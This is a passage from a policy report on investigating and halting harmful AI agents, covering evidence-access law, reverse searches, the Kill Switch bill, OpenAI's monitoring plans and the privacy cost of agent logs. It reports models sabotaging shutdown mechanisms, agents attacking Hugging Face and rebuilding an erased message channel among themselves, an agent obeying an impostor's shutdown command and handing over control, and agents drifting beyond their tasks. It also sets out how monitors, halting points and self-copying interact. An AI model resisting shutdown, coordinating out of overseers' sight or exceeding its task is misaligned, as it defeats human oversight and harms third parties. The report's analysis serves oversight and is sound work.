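They recommend that incident reports contain the exact model version, a description of the tools, and logs with sensitive material removed. Developers and operators would keep the complete logs for an initial period, with codes in place of users' names, and share them if an investigator asked. They might keep logs longer for agents that can do more damage, such as one with access to the user's shopping accounts. The longer period would apply to the forger's agent and also to the woman's, although neither she nor her agent has done anything suspicious.

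Investigators rarely need the user's name to find out what caused an incident, but they may need little more than the name to find out who was responsible. An access procedure could give engineers the transcript with the name removed, and let the police learn the name without reading the transcript. Nobody has settled how to divide information this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists as an open question what purposes incident reports should serve and what information they need for those purposes.

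In 2025 Ezell and colleagues found no secure system for sharing detailed incident data between organisations. They also warned that regulators might lack the expertise to analyse the data, and that companies were unsure whether documenting an incident would expose them to lawsuits.

### What US and European law already allow

In the United States, the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its section in the US Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out how the government can demand records. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a company established or represented in another. It has applied since 18 August 2026 everywhere in the EU except Denmark, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains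 the regulation's conditions. The table compares them with the American ones.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a company deleting records | On a government request, for 90 days, renewable for another 90 | By order, for 60 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Learn who a customer is | Subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance | Order approved by a prosecutor or judge |
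| Get other records of account use | Court order or warrant | Order approved by a judge |
| Read stored messages or files | Usually a warrant; in some cases a subpoena or court order, with notice to the customer | Order approved by a judge |
| Ordinary deadline | None in the Act | 10 days |
| Emergency | The company may disclose but doesn't have to | The company must disclose within 8 hours |
| Tell the customer | Not required for identity and other account records | Depends on national law, which may allow delay |

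Both systems make it easier to preserve records than to read them. This matters for agents because model providers often delete prompts after thirty days. Neither system can recover records that a company never stored or has already deleted.

The American rules also make it much easier to learn who a customer is than to read their files. With a subpoena, the police could ask a compute provider for the name, address, connection times and card number of the customer who rented a server. They would normally need a warrant to read the agent's transcripts on that server, which requires probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

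A court order for other account records falls between these. To get one, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.

A company can also disclose some records without any order. The section on voluntary disclosure in the US Code (2018) lets a provider give customer records, other than the content of communications, to anyone outside government. When agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox at Modal in July, the law wouldn't have stopped Modal from telling Hugging Face which customer had rented the sandbox. Voluntary disclosure could save days in an investigation, but it skips the independent approval, the notice and the audit.

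The European procedure has stronger checks. A request for content, or for data about how somebody used a service, must concern a suspected crime that can carry at least three years in prison or is on a list of offences, mainly attacks on computer systems. In certain cases, the authorities in the company's country are also notified and have ten days to object before the company releases anything. In an emergency, the company releases the data first, and those authorities have 96 hours to object to its use.

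Several gaps in the Regulation affect agents in particular. It excludes financial services and real-time interception, so investigators can't use it to get records of the forger's card payments or to monitor an agent while it is running. It also applies only to criminal matters, so it doesn't cover an agent that harms people through a malfunction when no crime is involved.

The system also had a poor start. In March 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive (ComplexDiscovery, *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*, 2026). On the day the Regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. Salgado and colleagues warn that authorities may not know where to send an order until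 companies have designated a representative.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* cites Article 72, on monitoring AI systems once they are in use, and Article 73, on documenting serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues add that providers of AI with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for these providers to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, but didn't explain how to do the analysis.

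These duties fall on the companies that provide AI. A CDN or a card network doesn't acquire them just because an agent uses its service. The duties also work only if the provider knows about the incident, and in July OpenAI went a week without knowing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Searching for an unknown user

In most requests for records, the police name a suspect's account and ask what it did. After an attack by an unknown agent, they have to ask which account was responsible. To answer, a company must run a reverse search, which covers the records of everyone who was active at the time, nearly all of whom are innocent.

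The best-known kind is the geofence warrant, which asks a technology company whose phones were near a crime scene. The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned one such warrant. In 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. He had apparently been using a phone, so the police got a warrant for Google's location records, which they opened in three steps:

1. Google gave them anonymous records for all 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during an hour around the robbery.
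2. The police picked nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of each one's movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The majority rejected both arguments, writing that people don't lose their privacy against the government just by doing ordinary things on their phones.

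The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid and sent that question back to a lower court. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the police chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. The anonymous records from the second step showed some users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

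A canary search for an agent works in much the same way, since each model provider searches every session in the time window. *Chatrie* was about location records, so it doesn't settle whether police would need a warrant for a canary search. But the majority compared location records to emails and documents that a user regards as their own, and a person's instructions to an agent seem at least as private. The Court treated bank records and dialled phone numbers as less revealing, so payment records may get less protection than prompts.

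A search for an exact code should expose almost no innocent people, while a geofence will usually include bystanders. The case for allowing exact searches is therefore fairly strong, provided that a judge approves the code and the time window.

A search for "semantic" canaries, such as an angry tone, is much closer to a geofence search because it also matches many innocent sessions. If investigators used it at all, they could open the results in stages, as Google did, and go back to a judge before each stage.

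*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes safeguards for canary searches. Providers would check who is sending each request, require a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep a record of each for audit. The limit could be particularly important because requests for data can grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

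In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. AI companies that let customers hold the encryption keys to the customers' logs may also become unable to answer warrants for those logs.

### Should emergency access be faster?

Even the emergency deadlines are long compared with how fast an agent can act. During the July attack, Hugging Face recorded roughly 150 to 180 actions an hour on average. At that rate, the agents could take more than a thousand further actions in the eight hours that European law gives a company to respond in an emergency. The ordinary ten-day deadline is about twice as long as the whole attack.

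Delays also add up when investigators must go from one company to the next. Suppose a pharmacy discovers a forged prescription two weeks after the order. The police ask the CDN for the network address, then ask the compute provider whose server it was and which model provider the server contacted. If each company takes ten days to answer, the police don't know which model provider to approach until 34 days after the order. A provider that deletes prompts after thirty days will have deleted the relevant ones before the police can ask it to preserve them.

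A faster procedure could prevent this and cover more kinds of harm than current emergency rules do. A US provider may release records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The European rules also cover threats to critical infrastructure, but only if an attack on it would endanger people. An agent emptying thousands of bank accounts probably wouldn't qualify under either.

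Slow procedures would also become a bigger problem if incidents multiplied. *Who Owns This Agent?* cites a forecast that 40% of business applications would include specialised agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast doesn't show how many of these agents will cause harm.

Supporters of faster access can also point out that US law already allows searches without a warrant in a real emergency. The Supreme Court said *Chatrie* did not cast doubt on that exception, even for geofence searches.

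The main argument against faster access is that it weakens independent approval when mistakes are most likely. A company with eight hours to respond has little time to question a request, and under the European system it normally sees only a certificate, which doesn't include all the reasons for the order. It can object to obvious errors but may miss others. It also risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses without a good reason. An impostor with a stolen police login could also exploit a rushed procedure much more easily.

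*Chatrie* shows that much can depend on whether a company has time to object. According to Justice Jackson, the police first asked for further data and account information on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

Checking afterwards is a weak substitute for checking beforehand. European authorities who object within 96 hours can restrict how investigators use the records, but the investigators have already seen them. The person concerned can challenge the order in court, but only once somebody tells them about it. In the US, the attorney general must report to Congress each year on voluntary emergency disclosures, but the report covers only those made to the Department of Justice, not those made to local police.

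A wider definition of emergency would add to these problems. If any ongoing financial loss counted as an emergency, much online fraud might qualify, and investigators would have less reason to use the ordinary procedure.

However, some of the urgent steps don't require anyone to disclose a name. An authority could send preservation requests on the first day to every company likely to have evidence, without waiting to find out which one does. If a model provider finds an exact match for a canary, it can suspend the account immediately, and a judge can decide later whether the police may learn whose it is. A mistaken suspension could still do harm, for instance if the woman's agent failed to reorder her medicine, but the provider can reverse it, unlike the disclosure of a name.

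This would not deal with a forger who has accounts at several providers. Each provider can suspend only the accounts it finds, and investigators may need to know who the forger is before they can link the other accounts to him.

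## How much do these records add to the ability to stop an agent?

Stopping an agent takes several steps, all of which have to succeed. A record that makes one step nearly certain won't help much if another step usually fails.

### The halting chain

Leaving aside the final check for surviving copies, the chance of stopping a harmful agent is the product of the chances of noticing it, attributing its actions, reaching a party that can stop it and getting that party to comply:

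```
P(stop) = P(notice)
        × P(attribute, if noticed)
        × P(reach, if attributed)
        × P(comply, if reached)
```

Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. This matters because the steps are related. For example, a careless forger is easier to notice and to trace. The delay is the sum of the time each step takes.

Suppose the police are looking for the agent that sends forged opioid prescriptions. The invented figures below compare a world without agent records to one where intermediaries and model providers keep them.

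| Step | Chance without records | Chance with records | Time without records | Time with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 50% | 60% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Attribute | 20% | 70% | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Reach | 80% | 80% | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Comply | 90% | 90% | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| **Whole chain** | **7%** | **30%** | **96 hours** | **48 hours** |

In this example, records halve the delay and make the police about four times as likely to stop the agent, mostly by improving attribution. But the police still fail 70% of the time. Even if records made the first two steps certain, the chance of success would be only 72%, because the police can't always find a party to act or get that party to comply.

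Records improve the chance of noticing harm only if somebody reads and understands them. For example, Sabin reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

These records help most with attribution, because a signature, a log or a canary search can connect an act to an account. A victim can sometimes defend itself without knowing the source of an attack, as Hugging Face did, but that doesn't stop the agent from attacking somebody else.

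Investigators can use records to find out which company to contact, but only if a company is able to stop the agent. If the forger runs both the agent and its model at home, only he can switch them off. Investigators might get his internet company to disconnect him, if they can find out who he is.

Records do little to ensure compliance, and even a clear duty to stop may not be enough. Perez cites a study that found pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon every one.

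### Where a running agent can be stopped

An agent's model produces only text, so it can send an email only through a program that has access to the email account.

This distinction helps anyone trying to stop an agent that resists. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. But a model's resistance has no effect unless the program carries it out, and the program is ordinary software. People can revoke its passwords, close its accounts or cut its connection whatever the model writes, provided that the agent can't change those controls.

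Perez identifies six places where somebody can interrupt a running agent:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What stopping it achieves | What can continue or restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model produces no new output | The program may carry out instructions it has already received |
| Connections to tools and services | Operator | The agent loses a tool, such as an email account | The program may try again, use another tool or find another route |
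| The program's server | Operator or compute provider | The program stops | Somebody can start it again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running and may finish actions it has begun |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The model loses the chips it needs | Chips already in use, since export controls restrict who can get chips and not how owners run them |
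| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | The machines at that site stop | Effects on other systems remain, and the power cut may corrupt logs |

For a self-hosted agent, the user takes the operator's place in this table, and also the model provider's place if the model runs locally.

Websites, CDNs and banks can also cut an agent off from the services it uses. They may have good records of the agent's activity, but each can block only the connections that go through it. A pharmacy that blocks the forger can't stop his agent from trying another pharmacy.

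Perez adds that the July incident revealed another place to intervene, the channel agents use to communicate. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company rebuilt that server by 8 July for other reasons, which erased the messages. The agents had a new message board working the same day.

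### Stopping safely

Stopping one part of an agent can leave the whole system in a dangerous or confused state. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction could cause the explosion operators wanted to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a planned order.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If a company's payroll agent loses access to its model halfway through a run, only half the staff may have been paid, and whoever restarts the agent could pay some of them twice.

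Stopping the forger's agent also takes more than one action. If the model provider closes his account after the agent has sent 25 of the 40 orders, some of those pharmacies may already be packing the drugs, and the program on his rented server might switch to another model and send the other 15. If the compute provider then deletes the server, investigators could lose the list of pharmacies they need to warn. It would be better to disconnect the server, copy its disk and then contact the pharmacies, but this requires several companies to act in the right order.

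The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a way to halt the system "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state, and that whether an agent is in one depends on which parts somebody stops and what they preserve.

No law coordinates the companies involved. Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven. None of the forty covers the servers or processors an agent runs on, or their electricity supply.

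Without such a law, investigators rely on voluntary cooperation. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. But one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Perez recommends a law that would let a government agency order compute providers, model hosts and similar companies to interrupt a specific agent's activity in an emergency. The agency would give reasons for each order, which would expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. Such a law would improve the chances of reaching a suitable party and getting it to comply. Records barely affect those chances.

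### What happens when an agent copies itself

Delay matters more if an agent can copy itself. Suppose an agent starts with 10 copies, and the number doubles every 12 hours. After *t* hours there are:

```
copies = 10 × 2^(t / 12)
```

With the 48-hour delay from the earlier example, there are 160 copies by the time anybody acts, compared with 2,560 with the 96-hour delay. Records that halve the delay therefore reduce the number of copies by a factor of 16.

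The companies involved may not find every copy. If they remove a share *c* of the copies, the rest will need this long to return to the previous number:

```
regrowth time = doubling time × log2(1 / (1 − c))
```

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to return to the original number of copies. If companies remove 90% of the 160 copies, the remaining 16 have to multiply tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or 40 hours. If companies remove 99%, one or two copies remain on average, and returning to 160 takes about 80 hours.

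So a tenfold reduction in survivors gives the companies only 40 more hours. Whether that is enough depends on how soon they can act again. If each search takes 48 hours and removes 90% of the copies, the 16 survivors grow to 256 before the second search. That search leaves about 26, and the number left keeps rising with each round.

They could reverse this by working faster or finding more copies. With a 36-hour delay, the 16 survivors grow to only 128, and the second search leaves about 13. With a 48-hour delay and 99% removal, the second search will probably leave none. The number of copies falls over time only if the delay between searches is shorter than the regrowth time.

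The 12-hour doubling time is invented, and no real agent could keep growing at a constant rate. Each copy needs a computer to run on and, if the model doesn't run on that computer, an account with a model provider. A shortage of either would slow the growth.

The model also treats all copies as equally easy to find, but those that survive the first search are likely to be the best hidden, so a second search might remove a much smaller share. However, investigators who have already found some copies know what to look for and may work faster.

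The number of copies is a poor measure of harm, because one agent that has stolen the right password could do more damage than a thousand that send spam.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9917, would require some companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

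The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

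A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. Every covered company would have to be able to take four measures:

1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. Cut off users' access.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident, a crime or a breach of the company's terms.
4. Shut the system down.

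The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these measures after a "covered incident". Such an incident could be behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It could also be an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

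The bill doesn't count incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would have covered the July attack, which began in an internal test. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that attack.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its technical records, notify affected users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check its compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

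The bill would help much more with agents from large companies than with self-hosted ones. If the forger's agent uses a model from a covered company, that company would have to be able to suspend his account. But his agent could then switch to another model, and the bill gives the government no power over the server the agent runs on. A compute provider isn't covered merely because it rents a machine to someone who runs an agent.

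If the forger runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he doesn't sell access to it or earn $500 million from it, so the bill doesn't apply to him. The model's developer couldn't help either, because it has no control over downloaded copies. The bill would let the department revise its definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their models. A revision could bring more developers under the law, but they still couldn't switch off those copies.

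The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with closed-weight models, which only their developers can run. In an interview quoted in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Congress had not passed it by early October. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a related power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). This power also applies to companies that provide models, not to those that host agents.

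### OpenAI's plan for automated shutdown

OpenAI committed to faster shutdowns in its August 2026 technical report on the July incident. It is developing tools that would let staff halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff didn't respond quickly to an urgent alert.

For now, people decide whether to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. The detectors send suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it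 is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

If OpenAI meets these targets, the process should take about an hour after the system detects a problem. In the copying example, an hour's delay would leave about 11 copies instead of 160. This is possible because a single company sees the agent's reasoning, knows whose agent it is and controls the machines. A bank or CDN that noticed the same agent would have to find and persuade other companies.

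Monitoring this closely is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI also says it used hindsight to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved, so it might not do as well against an agent that behaves differently.

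The automatic system in the technical report is for OpenAI's own tests, not for agents that its customers run. The commitment is also voluntary. The Next Web reports that in September OpenAI described its plans in a letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, but did not provide the logs from July. Casar complained that the company hadn't said whether it would commit to safeguards to guarantee that the incident wouldn't happen again.

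### Will harmful agents avoid the companies that keep records?

A criminal who knows which companies keep records can use companies that don't, or run everything at home. If many criminals do this, the records will mostly be about people who have no reason to hide.

Records add less when some harmful agents avoid the companies that keep them. In the first example, records raised the chance of stopping an agent from 7% to 30%. If half of all harmful agents avoided those companies, the average chance would be about 19%, so the gain would be half as large.

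Avoidance is a bigger problem when agents copy themselves. If 10% of the copies run on machines that no cooperating company can see, the first search might remove the other 90%, but the hidden copies would keep producing more. A second search would find only the new copies that had spread to visible machines.

But many harmful agents don't have an operator who is trying to hide. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone in July. Perez argues that ordinary agents are more likely to drift beyond their task in small steps than to deliberately resist shutdown, and cites a study in which a simple monitor detected most violations three or four steps before they happened. Stored records are well suited to catching this drift.

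Criminals who avoid commercial services may have to use a less capable model and buy hardware. This will discourage some of them and slow others down.

This cost is likely to fall as open-weight models improve. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the hacking abilities of its July agents. Records are therefore likely to become less useful against skilled criminals but still help with accidents and careless operators.

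### Can a wrongful halt be worse than no halt?

Any system that makes agents easier to stop will sometimes stop the wrong one, especially since nearly all agents are harmless. The woman who relies on an agent to get her antidepressant could run out of it, and stopping agents that a hospital or power company depends on could do much more harm.

The US government's order in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models shows how disruptive a broad halt can be. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July, nearly three weeks later. Security specialists lost access to a model they used to defend computer systems. According to Perez, the government never disclosed a specific national-security finding to justify the order.

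Attackers can also exploit an easy way to stop agents. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave him administrative control. Companies therefore need to verify who is requesting a halt, which adds to the delay.

But making a stop harder to use also has risks. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make passengers fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a passenger's clothing and strangled the passenger.

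The main reply to the objection is that a halt doesn't have to be total. Lieu describes the Kill Switch Act's approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill suggests intermediate measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to a backup. It also requires the government to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

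A simple calculation shows why milder measures need less evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is harmful, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *W* the harm of stopping it wrongly. Stopping the agent is worthwhile on average if:

```
p × H > (1 − p) × W,   or equivalently   p > W / (H + W)
```

Suppose an agent may be about to make $1,000 in fraudulent payments. If pausing an innocent agent for an hour costs its user $10, the pause is justified when the chance of fraud is above about 1%. If closing the account and deleting its files would cost an innocent user $1,000, the chance of fraud has to be above 50% to justify doing so.

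OpenAI applies similar reasoning to serious alerts, requiring staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. This makes sense for an internal test, where a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and computing power, but it could be dangerous if the agent manages a hospital's medicine supplies.

Companies can also delay actions that would be hard to undo. Perez suggests holding certain payments before they become final and keeping deleted files recoverable, so that people have time to intervene without shutting down the whole agent.

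These replies are weaker if the people affected can't challenge a halt quickly. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail and the company would have to go to court. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting a system, both of which Perez recommends.

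Better records can make wrongful halts less damaging by helping companies stop one user's agent without affecting other users. Anthropic could have kept its models available to Americans if it had known its users' nationalities. But it would have had to collect proof of nationality from every user, long before the government gave it any reason to ask.

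## What do the records reveal about people?

An agent does what its user asks, so a log of its actions also shows what the user wanted. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about the agents could be "tantamount to information about the users". They add that agents may be easier to watch than people because one operator handles everything an agent does. They also say that governments or operators could abuse this to monitor people's private lives.

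Someone who books a doctor's appointment, buys a train ticket and writes to a landlord leaves records with three unrelated companies. If an agent does all three jobs, its operator has records of them all. The agent may also carry information from one job to the next. *AI Agents and Memory*, a briefing from the US think tank New America, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the user later applies for disability accommodations, the agent draws on the earlier request without being told to. European data-protection law requires companies to collect data only for a specific purpose, and only as much as that purpose needs. New America points out that both rules are hard to apply to agents, which work by recombining data from many services.

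Agents can also leave more traces than a person would. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on the user's own machine and answer questions by searching the web. For each question, an agent visited 70 to 140 web domains in a short burst. The researchers used only what an internet provider can see, which is the sites the agent contacted and when. They showed a language model examples of questions and the visits that followed, then had it guess the questions behind new visits.

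The model's guesses recovered more than 73% of the content of the original questions, by the researchers' measure. Over several sessions, the model also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender and political ideology. The attack might do worse against real people, because some of the questions came from invented personas and the attack assumes that the user has no VPN. But it still worked when the pages were encrypted, and when the researchers hid 40% of the visits. A compute provider could collect the same information about an agent running on a rented server.

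### Joining three harmless-looking logs

Suppose the woman who reorders her antidepressant is careful. She rents her server under a made-up name, but she pays for both the server and the medicine with the same card. These are invented records from one morning in November:

| Company | What its record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CDN | At 09:00:14, network address 203.0.113.7 opened pharmacy.example/refill/sertraline | Any name or account |
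| Compute provider | Customer "greenfinch" rents the server at 203.0.113.7 and pays with card 4417 | Her real name, and what the server does |
| Bank | Card 4417 belongs to Anna Reed, 14 Mill Lane, and paid pharmacy.example $20 at 09:01 | What she bought |

The network address connects the CDN's record to the server, and the card number connects the server to the bank's customer. Anyone who has all three records knows that Anna Reed of 14 Mill Lane takes sertraline, and can guess that she has depression or an anxiety disorder. Her pharmacist already knows this and needs to, but the joined records would also reveal it to people who have no need to know.

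Someone could match the CDN's record to the bank's without the compute provider's record. If the pharmacy took only one $20 payment in the minute after the refill request, the two records probably describe the same order.

### Why removing names is weak protection

One way to protect people's privacy is to delete names and card numbers before anyone shares the logs. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) tested how well this works, using three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one wealthy country. The records had a code for each person instead of a name or account number, and gave the shop, day and price of each purchase.

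The researchers picked a few of a person's purchases at random and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. Their example is a man called Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data did both, that person must be Scott, and anyone who knows about those two visits can now look up everything else he bought. The researchers call the share of people who can be singled out in this way "unicity":

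```
unicity(p) = people singled out by p of their purchases
             ÷ all people tested
```

With four purchases, unicity was above 90%. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised it by 22% on average.

Making the records less precise gave people only limited protection. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, dates into 15-day periods and prices into broad bands. Four known purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%.

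In this study, "reidentified" means only that a single person's records fit the four known purchases. Somebody still has to know that those purchases were Scott's, so a stranger who had only the card data would learn no names. The known purchases were always correct because the researchers took them from the data itself, whereas a neighbour might misremember when Scott went to the bakery.

De Montjoye and colleagues expected web browsing records to be about as easy to reidentify as card records, but didn't test them. Agent logs are more revealing than the card data in one way, because they usually record the time of each action to the second rather than just the day. The number of actions logged will vary a lot. An agent that only reorders a prescription leaves three entries in three months, while one that handles somebody's shopping, travel and email may leave four in a morning. The outside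 knowledge needed to reidentify someone is easy to get, since every company the agent deals with has its own dated record of the same events.

What people write in their prompts can also reveal who they are to model providers. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studied services that pass prompts to a model provider without saying who sent them. The researchers acted as a provider trying to match these anonymous conversations to earlier ones from known customers. They set the matching to wrongly link at most 10% of unknown users to a known customer.

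The method correctly identified 50% to 75% of about 30 known users of coding agents from at least one conversation, but at most about 10% of several hundred or more known users of an ordinary chatbot. Guessing is easier in a group of 30, but programmers also return to the same project repeatedly, and a personal agent would often return to its user's affairs in the same way. Using software to rewrite the prompts and disguise who wrote them made almost no difference.

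AI agents can now also identify people from text with the names removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people and had AI agents with web search try to name those people. After the researchers masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews, at least one agent still identified 85.3% of the subjects.

That figure probably overstates the risk to an average person, because every interview came from information that was already public. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a similar attack on 1,250 real interviews about how people use AI. The attack produced 53 identifications that the researchers could verify, or about 4% of the interviews. Some of those only narrowed the subject down to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

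Chat logs can be enough to identify a person. In one case in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent read masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most twelve people and correctly named one of them. It did this by combining an employer, a topic, a rough location, a job and some dates, none of which identified anyone alone.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A company that searches its logs for harmful agents will also flag harmless ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If its detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

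| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,990,000 |

The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions, yet only about 1 flagged session in 1,100 is harmful:

```
9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%
```

If a person took ten minutes to check each alarm, the provider would need about 210 people working eight hours a day. They would spend nearly all of that time reading about innocent users' private business. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag about 1,100 times fewer harmless sessions.

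A second detector could help a lot. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 harmful sessions and 10 harmless ones would remain. But in practice, two detectors will often misclassify the same session. For example, an agent that orders a large but legitimate supply of opioids for a hospice would look suspicious to both.

Banks have decades of experience with this problem. US law requires them to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, when a transaction may involve a crime. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million of these reports from financial institutions in the 2023 financial year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 such banks. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median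 bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of one enquiry for every 600 alerts.

The banks' lobby wants lighter rules, and its figure leaves out investigators who use a report without contacting the bank. In a US Government Accountability Office survey for a 2020 study, more than 70% of staff who responded from six federal law-enforcement agencies said they had used reports filed under the banking-secrecy rules in their investigations. So the reports are useful, but mainly as a database that investigators search when they already have a name. Most of the customers in it have never faced an enquiry, and the law forbids banks to tell customers that a report exists. A similar system for agents could put the woman in a government database because her agent once ordered a double supply by mistake.

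### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

People can use a company's stored records in ways that neither the company nor its customers intended. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, and the publishers feared that evidence was disappearing.

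In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether the company could set deleted chats aside or anonymize them. In May, she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

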